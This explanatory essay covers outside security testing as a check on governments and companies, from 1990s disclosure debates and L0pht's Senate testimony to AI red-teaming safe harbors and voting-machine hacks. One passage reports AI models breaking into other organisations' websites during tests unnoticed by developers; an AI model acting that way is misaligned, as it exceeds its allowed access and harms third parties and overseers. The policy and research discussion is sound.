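# Hackers and Independent Technical Critics as a Check on Government and Company AI Systems

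## Who tests systems from outside, and how flaws are reported

An outside tester examines a computer system without being employed or contracted by its maker or operator. Over four decades, outside testers have examined voting machines, police spyware and phone locks, and more recently AI products such as chatbots and image generators. Some of this testing is invited, and a company or government sets the terms through a contest, a reward scheme or a vetted access programme. The rest is uninvited, meaning the maker or operator has not authorised it in advance.

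Testers of ordinary software look mainly for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone make a system do what its operator did not intend, such as hand over another user's password. Testers of AI systems look more broadly for flaws, meaning any harmful or unintended behaviour, including biased decisions, false statements and security holes. Makers search for flaws themselves, but they cannot find all of them, and they have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing ones. People have disputed since at least the 1990s whether outsiders make up for this and so act as a check on companies and governments.

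### The testers

Wau Holland and others founded the Chaos Computer Club in West Berlin in 1981. It is now a non-profit association with 25 regional groups in the German-speaking world. Its website reports about 5,500 members, and the minutes of its 2018 general assembly report 7,700. The club calls itself Europe's largest association of hackers, and it campaigns and lobbies on surveillance, privacy, freedom of information and data security. It became known for exposing flaws in state-run systems, and its members have since spoken before parliamentary committees and appeared as expert witnesses at Germany's constitutional court, according to the German broadcaster DW.

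Many testers do not belong to anything so formal. They know one another from conferences, mainly DEF CON, which meets every summer in Las Vegas, and its neighbour Black Hat. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of how hackers turned professional, describe a 1997 Black Hat talk in which a hacker called Hobbit described problems in Microsoft's products while one of the company's directors kept interrupting from the audience. As the conferences became established, they also attracted people who had learned security outside the hacker scene. Researchers who work alone still attend, and they may publish under a handle or their own name.

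University groups do much of the published work on AI. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 23 authors, mostly from universities such as MIT, Princeton and Stanford. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as someone attacking or misusing it would.

Technical critics audit a system or reason about its design without breaking into anything. ProPublica's reporters did this in 2016 with the risk scores that American courts use in criminal sentencing. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, did it for decades with computer networks. He often pointed out that big systems can collapse without being hacked, as AT&T's long-distance telephone network did in 1990.

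### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out the usual process for handling a software flaw. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between finders and makers. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it to the maker, or to a go-between if necessary. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue. Engineers then develop and test a remedy, ideally a patch. An older CERT/CC list also includes the final steps, in which the public learns of the flaw and the remedy together and users install the patch, which protects them only once it is installed.

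A reported flaw may get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue started in 1999 and managed by the MITRE Corporation. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that CVE numbers are now accompanied by standard names for the affected product and the type of weakness, and by a severity score. An organisation can use this information to quickly work out whether its own systems are at risk.

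Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. What counts as a fair delay is a matter of convention. Google's Project Zero, a team of bug hunters who count as outside testers when they examine another company's product, gives the maker 90 days. If a patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The team's *90+30 policy* shortens the 90 days to seven when attackers are already using the flaw.

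In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google's Project Zero publicly names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but holds back the technical details. In early November 2026 the team's running list, *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025), showed that it had reported flaws to Apple on 30 October and that Apple's 90 days to fix them would run out on 28 January 2027. Ninety days may come to seem too long. CPO Magazine reports that attackers with AI tools could soon find flaws at "machine speed", so public and private organisations may have to overhaul how they receive reports and fix flaws.

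### L0pht and the argument over publishing

Outsiders were testing systems before these conventions for reporting flaws existed. In the early 1990s, CERT published advisories that many administrators found too vague to act on. In response, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an open mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability in full, in 1993. Goerzen and Coleman treat it as a hub of the "full disclosure" movement, whose supporters believed that publishing and discussing flaws was the best way to get rid of them. Opponents said full disclosure helped attackers and put pressure on makers that was close to extortion.

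The movement got its most public hearing on 19 May 1998, when the seven Boston hackers of L0pht Heavy Industries testified before a US Senate committee under names such as Mudge, Weld Pond and Space Rogue. They held day jobs and bought their own equipment. The National Security Archive (2019) calls it the Senate's first hearing on cybersecurity. The hackers made the news by saying they could make the Internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. CBS News reported that security experts thought such claims might be hyperbole, and L0pht's evidence for this one came from its own laboratory, which is very different from a live network.

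In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), Mudge told senators that his advisories had led companies to release patches, but that companies often did nothing until he went public, because ignoring a problem was cheaper. Weld Pond described companies that wrote a fix and gave it privately, only to the customers who complained. Mudge granted that publication also helped attackers, who read the same advisories, but said that an administrator who knows of a hole can disconnect the machine or put another defence in front of it, even when there is no patch.

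In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, Weld Pond wrote that software companies responded very differently to researchers who had no intention of publishing than they did to him when he reported flaws for L0pht. He had a stake in the argument and gave anecdotes rather than counts, but he had seen the process from the inside, and CERT itself soon concluded that secrecy about flaws needed a time limit.

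L0pht's written statement asked for makers to get advance notice of flaws, so long as this did not delay a timely announcement to customers. Bugtraq's moderator, Aleph One (1999), suggested in *Administrivia* giving a maker one or two weeks to respond before posting. CERT had long preferred to say nothing, but in October 2000 it promised to publish flaws within 45 days, though without code for exploiting them, as ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) reported. A year later Microsoft and five security firms, including @stake, which had bought L0pht, agreed to keep details out of their first public advisories. The agreement, which Poulsen (2001) described in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* as a coalition against full disclosure, caused an immediate row.

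Coordinated disclosure has since become the default. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* recommends it for most open-source projects. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and Cattell and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process.

In a bug bounty, a system's maker pays for flaw reports that meet its rules. The idea was once radical, but Google, the US Department of Defense, Starbucks and hundreds of others now run bounties, according to the Saltzman Institute at Columbia University. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few intermediaries, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, organise a growing share of the trade. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed the hackers who do this work and portray them as gig workers with little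 job security.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

Flaw reporting assumes that a fault is in the code, that anyone with the same version can reproduce it, and that a patch removes it. These assumptions all hold for ordinary software, but none of them holds for machine-learning models.

AI systems behave differently from run to run, and everyone expects them to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. The maker learns almost nothing from a report that the filter let one bad email through, and a thousand such reports may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report of an easy, repeatable way round the filter is useful. Some outputs, by contrast, are ones a maker would consider unacceptable even once. For flaws between these extremes, somebody has to judge how often is too often, so a useful report needs a rate as well as an example.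 Fixing a flaw can also be complicated, since it may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for.

Consumer models also tend to run on the company's own servers. Users usually cannot see which version they are using, and the company can change it without notice. Once the company has fixed a flaw, nobody outside can reproduce it, so the finder's only evidence is screenshots and whatever the company confirms. Longpre and colleagues add that testers need an account and a model that stays the same while they study it. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model, a separate filter that blocked the question, or the website cutting off the answer. A model with downloadable weights avoids much of this, because a tester can keep a copy. But researchers prefer to test the systems that millions of people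 already use, and the makers of those systems rarely give deep access.

CVE's definition of a vulnerability also excludes bias, because it covers only flaws that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A tester might find that a model treats a group badly even though its maker advertised it as unbiased and an independent auditor, who never examined that group, agreed. The people in that group need to know, but CVE has no place to record the finding. Cattell and colleagues counted only two machine-learning entries in CVE in 2024.

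They propose a broader term, "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The maker writes that statement, so a maker that promises little would have few flaws. To address this, their proposal widens the scope to cover common uses that the maker did not foresee, and gives disputes to an independent panel. The panel would be needed because a damning set of examples may turn out to be ordinary error, and a company can dismiss a sound report by citing error rates that only it can see.

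*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that AI failures may carry over from one model to another, so a single finding can concern several competing companies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the reporting channels existed. Three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest seven. To identify the model, most forms asked only for its name, although engineers also need the version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to fill in a form for each company.

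Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" flaw reporting for software. They propose their own remedy, a single form that can send one report to many recipients, but do not yet have figures on whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Neither fact undermines their comparison of the forms.

### What a check requires

Outside testing works as a check only if someone can examine the system, is free to speak about what they find, and is heard by somebody with the power to compel a fix. The witnesses at the L0pht hearing had run into trouble with all three.

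Stefan Von Neumann of L0pht told the senators that Microsoft's licence made it illegal to take Windows apart and study it. Mudge compared this to buying a car and not being allowed to open the hood. Someone testing a hosted AI model doesn't have a copy of it, only an account that the company can close. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers have lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

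Testers' freedom to speak depends partly on the law and partly on their livelihoods. In its written statement, L0pht said employers had asked members not to publish some findings because the employers feared losing their standing with Microsoft. AI researchers describe a vaguer pressure. Some are unsure what they may release, so they share results only with close contacts. This account comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the worry exists but not how common it is.

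Compelling a fix is the hardest of the three. L0pht once tested a large network-security firm with the firm's agreement. Within a day it was inside the financial machines, and within a week it controlled every multi-user computer on the network. L0pht presented its findings, and the firm chose not to close the holes. L0pht had been free to look and to report, but only the firm heard the findings, and it was free to ignore them. A court, regulator, legislature or very large customer could have changed that. The witnesses kept returning to liability for this reason. They said a bicycle-lock maker would pay up to $1,000 if a thief beat its $30 lock, while companies that sold "secure" software owed their customers nothing when the security failed.

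Senator Fred Thompson, the chairman, told the group that it was performing a valuable service, and his fellow senator Joseph Lieberman asked its members to think about what lawmakers might do. The Benton Institute's *A disaster foretold -- and ignored*, which summarises a retrospective written 17 years later, says that little came of the episode and calls it a missed opportunity.

Publicity put some of the pressure on companies that the law did not. Goerzen and Coleman credit years of public attacks by hackers with damaging Microsoft's reputation until, in 2002, Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority and it began hiring its former critics. The campaign had begun in earnest about five years earlier, against a company that was marketing Windows NT as secure.

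## Four views of uninvited testing

The hackers who embarrassed Microsoft in the 1990s were uninvited, and people still disagree about whether testers like them deserve protection. Some say they do, because makers will not look hard enough at their own systems. Others say testers should ask permission first. Some officials think publishing flaws can do more damage than the flaws themselves, and some experienced testers doubt that finding flaws achieves much unless somebody is required to fix them.

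Supporters and opponents of uninvited testing answered each other at a hearing on 17 April 2024. The hearing was about whether to exempt AI research from section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The transcript is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024).

### Makers have reasons not to look

Longpre and colleagues argue that an AI company that limits outside research avoids bad headlines and lawsuits but harms the public. They add that in-house safety teams may be too small, or their members too alike, to represent users around the world, so bad faith does not explain everything. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, told the Copyright Office hearing that some companies do not want anyone investigating how their models produce bias, while others have perhaps one or two people to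 answer researchers' emails. Harley Geiger, who founded the Hacking Policy Council, added that even large companies often do not know what their models will do, so nobody should expect them to find every flaw.

Paying outsiders to test does not remove the problem if the company picks them. Longpre and colleagues quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil-society groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* points out that developers advertise their models as safe based on internal red teaming but do not release results that anyone else could reproduce.

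Longpre and colleagues worry about the precedent set by social media. Platforms used their terms of service to control who could study public posts, and researchers reported account suspensions and cease-and-desist letters. AI companies have even more control, because other people's conversations with a chatbot are not public. Longpre and colleagues therefore want a safe harbor, a commitment that protects testers who follow stated rules from lawsuits and account bans. It would cover good-faith research, which is testing that aims to find and correct flaws and takes care to avoid harm.

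Recent events support the premise that makers miss problems in their own systems. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) says that AI developers whose models broke into other organisations' websites during tests failed to detect most of the incidents until long afterwards. This is evidence that the makers monitored their models poorly, but it does not show that outside testers would have caught the incidents sooner.

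McKinney and Python wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. EFF has also asked for changes to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access. In a memo to the second Trump administration, it said the act discourages the work of security researchers, who often have to break a website's or company's terms of use to find serious vulnerabilities.

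The Hacking Policy Council wants similar protection, but it describes itself as a group of industry experts, many of whose members deploy and test AI systems themselves. Its *What We Do* lists preventing new legal restrictions on AI red teaming as one of its goals.

In a related dispute in Germany, the Chaos Computer Club has opposed section 202c of the criminal code since at least 2008. The section punishes people who make, obtain or pass on "hacker tools" in preparation for a computer crime. The club's statement on a constitutional complaint against the section, *Derzeitige und zukünftige Auswirkungen der Strafrechtsänderung auf die Computersicherheit* (Kurz, Lindner and colleagues, 2008), began by comparing software to ordinary tools. System administrators also use these programs to check their own networks.

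The German government has conceded part of the point. The justice ministry's draft reform, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024), warned that computer-crime law risked deterring acts that benefit society. But the draft left section 202c unchanged, and the club objected, according to heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*. The article also reported that the justice minister, Marco Buschmann, saw no need to change the section because ethical hackers would lack the criminal intent it requires. In August 2026, Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), was still complaining that the law prevented outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly.

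### Testers should ask first

Morgan Reed, president of ACT, a trade association for app makers, argued at the Copyright Office hearing that testers should get permission first. A company that sees someone attacking its system cannot tell why. Reed said that a tester who has not contacted the company beforehand is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker", and that a security manager who did not put up every possible barrier would be neglecting the job.

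Geiger described a researcher who loses an account for studying discrimination in an AI system, then opens another with a different email address and credit card. Someone who had lost an account for fraud might do the same. Reed asked whether researchers would carry some kind of identifying token, because without one the company would have to treat them as intruders.

Operators must also consider their other users. Steven Englund, a lawyer representing film, music, video-game and news-publishing associations, said that limits on accounts and requests ration a scarce resource, so a tester who bypasses them may take capacity from paying customers. Longpre replied that the researchers he knew paid for their accounts and used the ordinary service.

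The copyright owners were mainly concerned about their property. Englund argued that because so many products now contain AI, a right to test "AI" could become a right to break the digital locks on games consoles and streaming services. Reed said a competitor might test a rival's model in the name of research and use the results to train its own.

AI companies let some outsiders test their systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a talk in which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three routes: a network of external red teamers looking for new risks, assessments by specialists such as government AI safety institutes, and support for independent research. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said government researchers found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities in models the companies gave them.

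Reed proposed better communication with researchers who felt shut out, and he generously offered to help. Longpre had already told the hearing that his laboratory had emailed OpenAI before a project and got no reply. He and Geiger also doubted that the idea could work on a large scale, because thousands of researchers would have to negotiate with every company whose product they wanted to test. Geiger thought each negotiation would reduce their independence. A system that depends on knowing someone who can reach Microsoft favours people who are already well connected.

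### Publication can do more harm than the flaw

The main argument for keeping a vulnerability secret is that it has not yet hurt anyone if no attacker knows about it. Publishing it informs every attacker at once, including those who would never have found it, while many of the people at risk are slow to install the fix. Some of the best support for this argument comes from a critic of secrecy. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, EFF's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Guariglia (2026) calls the time between a fix appearing and a user installing it the "patch gap". He says it is far too long on many government and critical systems, and that some systems may be impossible to patch. An announcement leaves the owner of an unpatchable system with only the stopgaps that Mudge described to the Senate.

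AI makes the worry more pressing. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the most advanced AI agents can now identify new vulnerabilities on their own. An attacker with such an agent may need only a hint about where to look.

Some election officials worry as much about losing voters' trust as about attacks. A hacker who takes over a voting machine on a conference table has shown that the machine has a flaw, but not that anyone could exploit it in a guarded polling place, let alone that anyone has. Voters may not notice the difference, and a losing candidate has an incentive to obscure it. Patching the machine later may not restore the trust of people who have already decided that the count is rigged.

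Security agencies also keep flaws secret so that they can use them. Guariglia describes how the US National Security Agency kept vulnerabilities open for surveillance, including the one behind its EternalBlue tool, until criminals and hostile states found and used the same exploits. He argues that anyone may discover a vulnerability, since it is a fact about the program, and that AI will make independent discovery more common. On his account, secrecy is therefore becoming less valuable and prompt fixing more valuable. Advances in AI thus support both sides of the argument, because they make a published hint more dangerous and an unpublished flaw less likely to stay secret.

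### Finding flaws is a weak check on its own

Sven Cattell, who helps organise the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker conference, invites people to attack AI systems but is sceptical about what red teaming achieves. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* reports his objection that it does not deal with "unknown unknowns". AI flaws emerge unpredictably, so a single exercise reveals little about flaws nobody thought to look for. The DEF CON organisers want a shared system for tracking AI flaws, similar to the CVE catalogue for software. Cattell does not expect anyone to build an unbreakable model, but he wants any break to be "expensive and short lived". That depends at least as much on how fast the maker responds as on who finds the flaw.

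The statement of intent and scope that Cattell and his co-authors want from makers would also give testers a standard to test against. Other scholars stress access. Longpre and colleagues quote Friedler and colleagues, who hold that external red teaming is effective only if the testers can see the whole system. A tester with only a chat window might find a hundred bad answers and still not know why the model gives them or how many more there are.

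Another objection is that testing comes too late. One speaker at a workshop on outside evaluation of AI estimated from experience that about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure development practices, according to a write-up by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. She also wanted closer links between the people who find problems and the people who can fix them. But even a close link can fail if nobody has a duty to fix the problems, as L0pht found with its own client.

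Campaigners for paper ballots point out that testers can find flaws in a voting machine but can never prove that none remain. If each voter marks or checks a paper ballot, officials can count the paper by hand and compare the totals, so the result no longer depends on the software being sound. These campaigners therefore think hackers are most useful when they persuade a state to buy a system whose results people can verify without relying on security testing.

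### Which views fit together

Protection and permission conflict less than the two camps' language suggests. Geiger told the Copyright Office hearing that companies should remain free to block testers and close their accounts. The exemption he wanted would only stop a company from suing testers afterwards under section 1201. Once Reed understood this, he said such protection "could be good, could be not", and that his main doubt was whether the Copyright Office was the right place to create it. He agreed that testing for bias was critical and that the industry could not regulate itself alone. The camps disagree more sharply about account bans, which Longpre and colleagues want companies to stop using against good-faith testers and which Reed regards as basic security.

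Some makers have moved closer to the testers' position. The German carmakers' association (VDA) recommends in *Anpassung des Strafrechts bzgl. der Durchführung von Cybersecuritytests* (2026) that whether a security test is a crime should no longer depend only on the owner's consent. Carmakers must by law look for security holes in their vehicles, but the association says that even the specialists they hire risk prosecution.

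HackerOne, whose business is invited testing, has sought a compromise. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told the hearing that bounties and access programmes were helpful but could not replace legal protection. CyberScoop reports that the company has since drawn up a framework under which AI companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Such a promise in effect gives advance permission to anyone who follows the rules.

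People can also support protecting uninvited testers while being cautious about publishing what they find. The rules that Longpre and colleagues propose require coordinated disclosure, usually with a 90-day delay. That would satisfy someone who fears early publication, but not someone who wants a flaw kept secret permanently.

People who think testing is a weak check can accept any of these arrangements, because they object to what happens before and after the test. Guariglia holds both positions. He wants the government to disclose the flaws it finds and to pay for critical software written in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which he says cause at least 65% of software vulnerabilities.

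### The questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, starting with whether outsiders find flaws that official checks miss. A list of published flaws cannot settle this, because the maker may already have known about them. Stronger evidence comes from flaws found in systems that a maker or certifier had already examined and passed. Longpre suggested one place to look when he told the Copyright Office hearing that AI models are far more vulnerable in other languages than in English, where companies test most thoroughly.

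Whether publishing flaws helps depends on how often attackers would have found them anyway and how quickly users get the fixes. Reported vulnerabilities worldwide rose 25% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik. That fits Guariglia's prediction that flaws are becoming easier to find, although more diligent reporting would produce the same rise. AI differs from most software in how fixes reach users, because a company can update a hosted model for all its users at once, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

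In 2024, company programmes for invited testing had failings that limited how well they could replace uninvited testing. Longpre said that many leading researchers had applied to the programmes and never heard back. Geiger pointed out that the programmes usually dictate which methods testers may use and what they may disclose. He added that a shop that builds another company's model into its website may have no programme, even though the model may behave differently there. Companies could correct some of these failings by admitting more people on looser terms. They would find it harder to give up control over what testers publish, because that control is much of what they gain from inviting them.

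The evidence that law deters testing is harder to weigh, because a deterred researcher publishes nothing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their informal sample leaves out people who had given up or never started. It is also unclear which rules deter researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, but Englund told the hearing that he had searched the letter for any mention of section 1201 and found only complaints about terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot change. New AI laws may do little to deter or protect researchers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that they regulate developers, not researchers, and that none contains a safe harbor.

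The last question is whether protection can exclude abusers. Longpre and colleagues would judge testers afterwards by what they did, and anyone who broke the disclosure rules or an existing law would lose the protection. Reed objected that a company has to decide during the attack, when it knows much less. Both can be right, because a court can check whether the tester reported the flaw and deleted the data, while a security team watching a suspicious account cannot. A rule against account bans is therefore more likely to shield abusers than a rule against lawsuits. Judging afterwards can also burden honest testers, who may have to prove what they intended. The Gesellschaft für Informatik welcomed the German draft reform but warned that researchers would have trouble doing so in practice.

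## What outside testers found in voting machines

Voting machines offer the longest record of whether outsiders find flaws that official checks miss, because governments usually test and approve the machines before anyone votes on them.

Most of the early cases concern paperless machines, which store votes only in electronic memory. Many American counties bought them after the disputed presidential election of 2000, when Florida's punch-card ballots were hard to count. If the software in a paperless machine gets the votes wrong, there are no paper ballots to recount.

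### Diebold's leaked code

In January 2003 Bev Harris, who ran a public relations firm from her home in Washington state, was researching a book on electronic voting when she came across an unprotected website. It held manuals, software patches and source code for the voting machines of Diebold, one of the largest American suppliers. The site turned up "on about the 15th page of Google", she told the Berkman Klein Center's *Diebold vs The Bloggers*. Its developer told Harris, in an interview published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, that it had been up for years and sometimes held material for certification boards.

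Harris had no training in computer science, but she recognised what the files were and downloaded them. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues then studied nearly 50,000 lines of code for the AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen machine, in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004). Diebold's voting systems were in use in 37 states. The team had neither a machine nor the code for the central system that added up the results.

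The testers found that a voter with a forged voter card could vote repeatedly without the machine detecting it. A poll worker could change votes or work out who had cast them. When machines sent in their results, the software did not check who was receiving them or whether anyone had altered them on the way. The programmers had left many notes about bugs to fix, but none about these problems.

The findings came out on 23 July 2003. Two days later, Diebold's *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) objected that the researchers had tested an older version of the software, on a device and an operating system it was not designed for. Maryland and Ohio hired three firms to investigate. Diebold was right that the code was old, but Kohno and colleagues report that the firms confirmed the findings and saw many of the same flaws in newer versions, including the one on machines that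 Maryland had recently bought. One firm, RABA, carried out some of the attacks in a mock election.

### Tests on real Diebold machines

Ion Sancho, who ran elections in Leon County, Florida, let outsiders test the county's voting equipment. In a statement that Daily Kos (2005) reproduced, he said that the campaign group Black Box Voting approached him in January 2005, and that the computer experts Herbert Thompson and Harri Hursti then tested it three times over four months. In a further test that December, Hursti altered the memory card of a Diebold machine that scans paper ballots, and the machine reported the wrong winner of a mock vote. Leon County stopped using Diebold's machines.

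California, which also used Diebold machines, asked three computer scientists to review the part of the software that Hursti had attacked. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) reported several vulnerabilities. They also noted that the laboratories responsible for federal testing had reviewed the rest of the code but had never thoroughly reviewed the small programs involved.

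In May 2006 Hursti reported worse flaws in Diebold's touchscreen machines. Rubin and Felten (2006), in *Report Claims Very Serious Diebold Voting Machine Flaws*, called the flaws easily the most serious they had seen in any voting machine and said Hursti had held back some details for that reason. They found the report credible but could not confirm it without a machine.

Felten's group at Princeton got a Diebold AccuVote-TS from a private party. The National Association of State Election Directors had certified its software, which dated from 2002. In September 2006, *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*, by Feldman, Halderman and Felten, showed that someone alone with the machine for one minute could install a program that moved votes from one candidate to another and altered every log to match. The researchers also built a virus that spread between machines on the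 memory cards that election staff use to load ballots and collect results. Better software could prevent some of these attacks, but other weaknesses were in the hardware.

### The Nedap machine in the Netherlands and Germany

About 90% of Dutch voters used the Nedap ES3B voting machine. In the summer of 2006, a group of computer experts started a campaign against it under the name "We do not trust voting computers". One town lent them a machine and another sold them two. *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, by Gonggrijp and Hengeveld, describes about a month's work, done without source code or the maker's consent, to publish results before the parliamentary election that November.

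The campaigners had claimed that the machine could play chess, and Jan Groenendaal, whose company sold it, had written that he would like to see that. They made it play, though not very well. Then they wrote a version of its election software that gave false results. Anyone with brief access to a machine could install this version by swapping the program chips. They also found that an ordinary radio receiver a few metres away could sometimes reveal which party a voter had chosen.

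An Irish government commission had already described the chip swap in 2004, when Ireland was considering a similar machine. The Dutch minister responsible had told parliament that the Irish situation was fundamentally different.

The Dutch government responded by sealing the machines and fitting chips that nobody could reprogram. An attacker could still swap in their own chips, and a study for the government later found ways round the seals. The country's security service also confirmed the radio problem. Seals and guards can hinder someone trying to open a machine, but they can't stop someone listening from outside the polling station. Pieters, in *Combatting electoral traces*, calls the radio problem the crucial issue in the Dutch decision to abandon voting machines. The government went back to paper ballots in 2008.

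About two million Germans voted on closely related Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. The national metrology institute had examined sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them, but the ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing the maker's business secrets. Two voters challenged the election. The Chaos Computer Club, which had worked with the Dutch group, told the court that someone with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap a machine's storage chips in under five minutes.

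The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that using the machines had been unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. A message on the screen or a printed total at the end of the day is not enough, because both come from the software that the voter would be checking. The court said a voting machine could still be acceptable if, for example, it also printed a paper record that the voter checked and officials kept for a recount.

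The Chaos Computer Club, which had campaigned for a public, understandable count, welcomed the ruling in *Federal Constitutional Court Stops Electronic Voting Roulette* (2009). The judges, however, relied on the general point that errors or manipulation in voting software are hard to see and can affect many votes at once, rather than on the club's technical case. They left open whether the machines met the technical rules. They also held that neither official testing nor publishing the source code could make up for the lack of a check by ordinary voters, since only specialists can judge the tests or the code. By that reasoning, voters should not have to rely on the word of either hackers or officials.

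### An arrest in India and a German counting program

Alex Halderman, of the Princeton study, and Gonggrijp later worked with Hari Prasad, an engineer from Hyderabad. India's Election Commission called its machines tamper-proof and did not let independent researchers take them apart. Prasad obtained one from a source he would not name, and in 2010 the three men showed that someone with brief access could change votes by replacing a part or attaching a small device. That August the police arrested Prasad over the alleged theft of the machine and pressed him to name his source. He spent a week in custody before a court granted bail. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered the commission to introduce printed slips that let voters check their choice.

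In 2017 the Chaos Computer Club examined PC-Wahl, a program that many German authorities used to collect and send preliminary election results. The approval rules for voting machines did not cover it, because nobody used it to vote. The club showed that an attacker could tamper with the program's updates and with the figures it sent. The maker issued fixes before that September's federal election, though the club considered the first ones inadequate. Germans voted on paper ballots, so officials could have corrected false figures, though these could still have caused confusion on election night.

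### When officials opened their systems

Some governments gave outsiders the access that these testers had to find for themselves. In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered a "top-to-bottom review" of voting systems that the state had already approved, and gave university-led teams the machines and their source code. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008) attacked one maker's system for California and another's for a similar review in Ohio. They report that California decertified the systems and that the Ohio review recommended doing the same. Bowen immediately reapproved California's systems under strict conditions, which limited most touchscreen machines to a minor role. Also in 2007, Florida commissioned a code review as part of certification, according to Florida State University's *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software*.

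In 2010, Washington, D.C., invited anyone to attack its new internet voting system during a mock election, a few weeks before voters were due to use it. Researchers from the University of Michigan took control within two days, exposed the secret ballots and changed the votes. Officials took almost two working days to notice. They dropped their plan to let people return ballots online that November.

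In 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of its internet voting system. The system shuffled votes to hide who had cast them, then produced a mathematical proof that was supposed to show that nobody had altered them during the shuffle. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw that would have let an insider change votes and still produce a proof that passed. Researchers then found a second flaw, in the version that some cantons were already using, and Swiss Post suspended the system before the next vote.

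The Australian state of New South Wales kept the code and detailed design of its iVote internet voting system secret. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes how researchers found, during a state election, that an attacker could read votes, replace them and get around the step in which voters confirm their choice. The system had been through years of planning and an official security assessment. The researchers say the secrecy prevented them from reporting the flaws before voting began.

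The Australian Capital Territory uses a voting system called eVACS, which Kohno and colleagues mentioned in 2004 as an example of open-source voting. By 2020, anyone who wanted to study the code had to sign a strict secrecy agreement. *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024* (2024) says the agreement prevented an independent analysis that year and delayed the discovery of counting bugs. The territory released the code openly in 2024, and outsiders reported several flaws before that year's election. Officials corrected one, a bias in the software's random selections, but a flaw that threatened ballot secrecy had no simple fix.

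### Why certification missed the flaws

Certifiers mostly did not test whether voting machines could resist an attack. The Nedap machine met every Dutch requirement, and Gonggrijp and Hengeveld list what those requirements covered: buttons of a certain size, no electric shocks in damp conditions, and no lost votes in a power cut. None of them dealt with attacks. Feldman and colleagues make a similar complaint about the American federal standards of 2002, which seemed to focus on whether a machine was reliable when nobody was trying to cheat.

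The testing method was also poorly suited to finding security flaws. A laboratory can heat a machine, shake it and run a practice election on it, but this shows only that the machine works under those conditions, and an attacker will look for others. To find them, someone has to read the design and ask how to break it, and there was little sign that anyone had. In the history of the Diebold code, Kohno and colleagues found a single trace of outside review, a note that a programmer had rearranged some code to satisfy a testing laboratory's rule on programming style.

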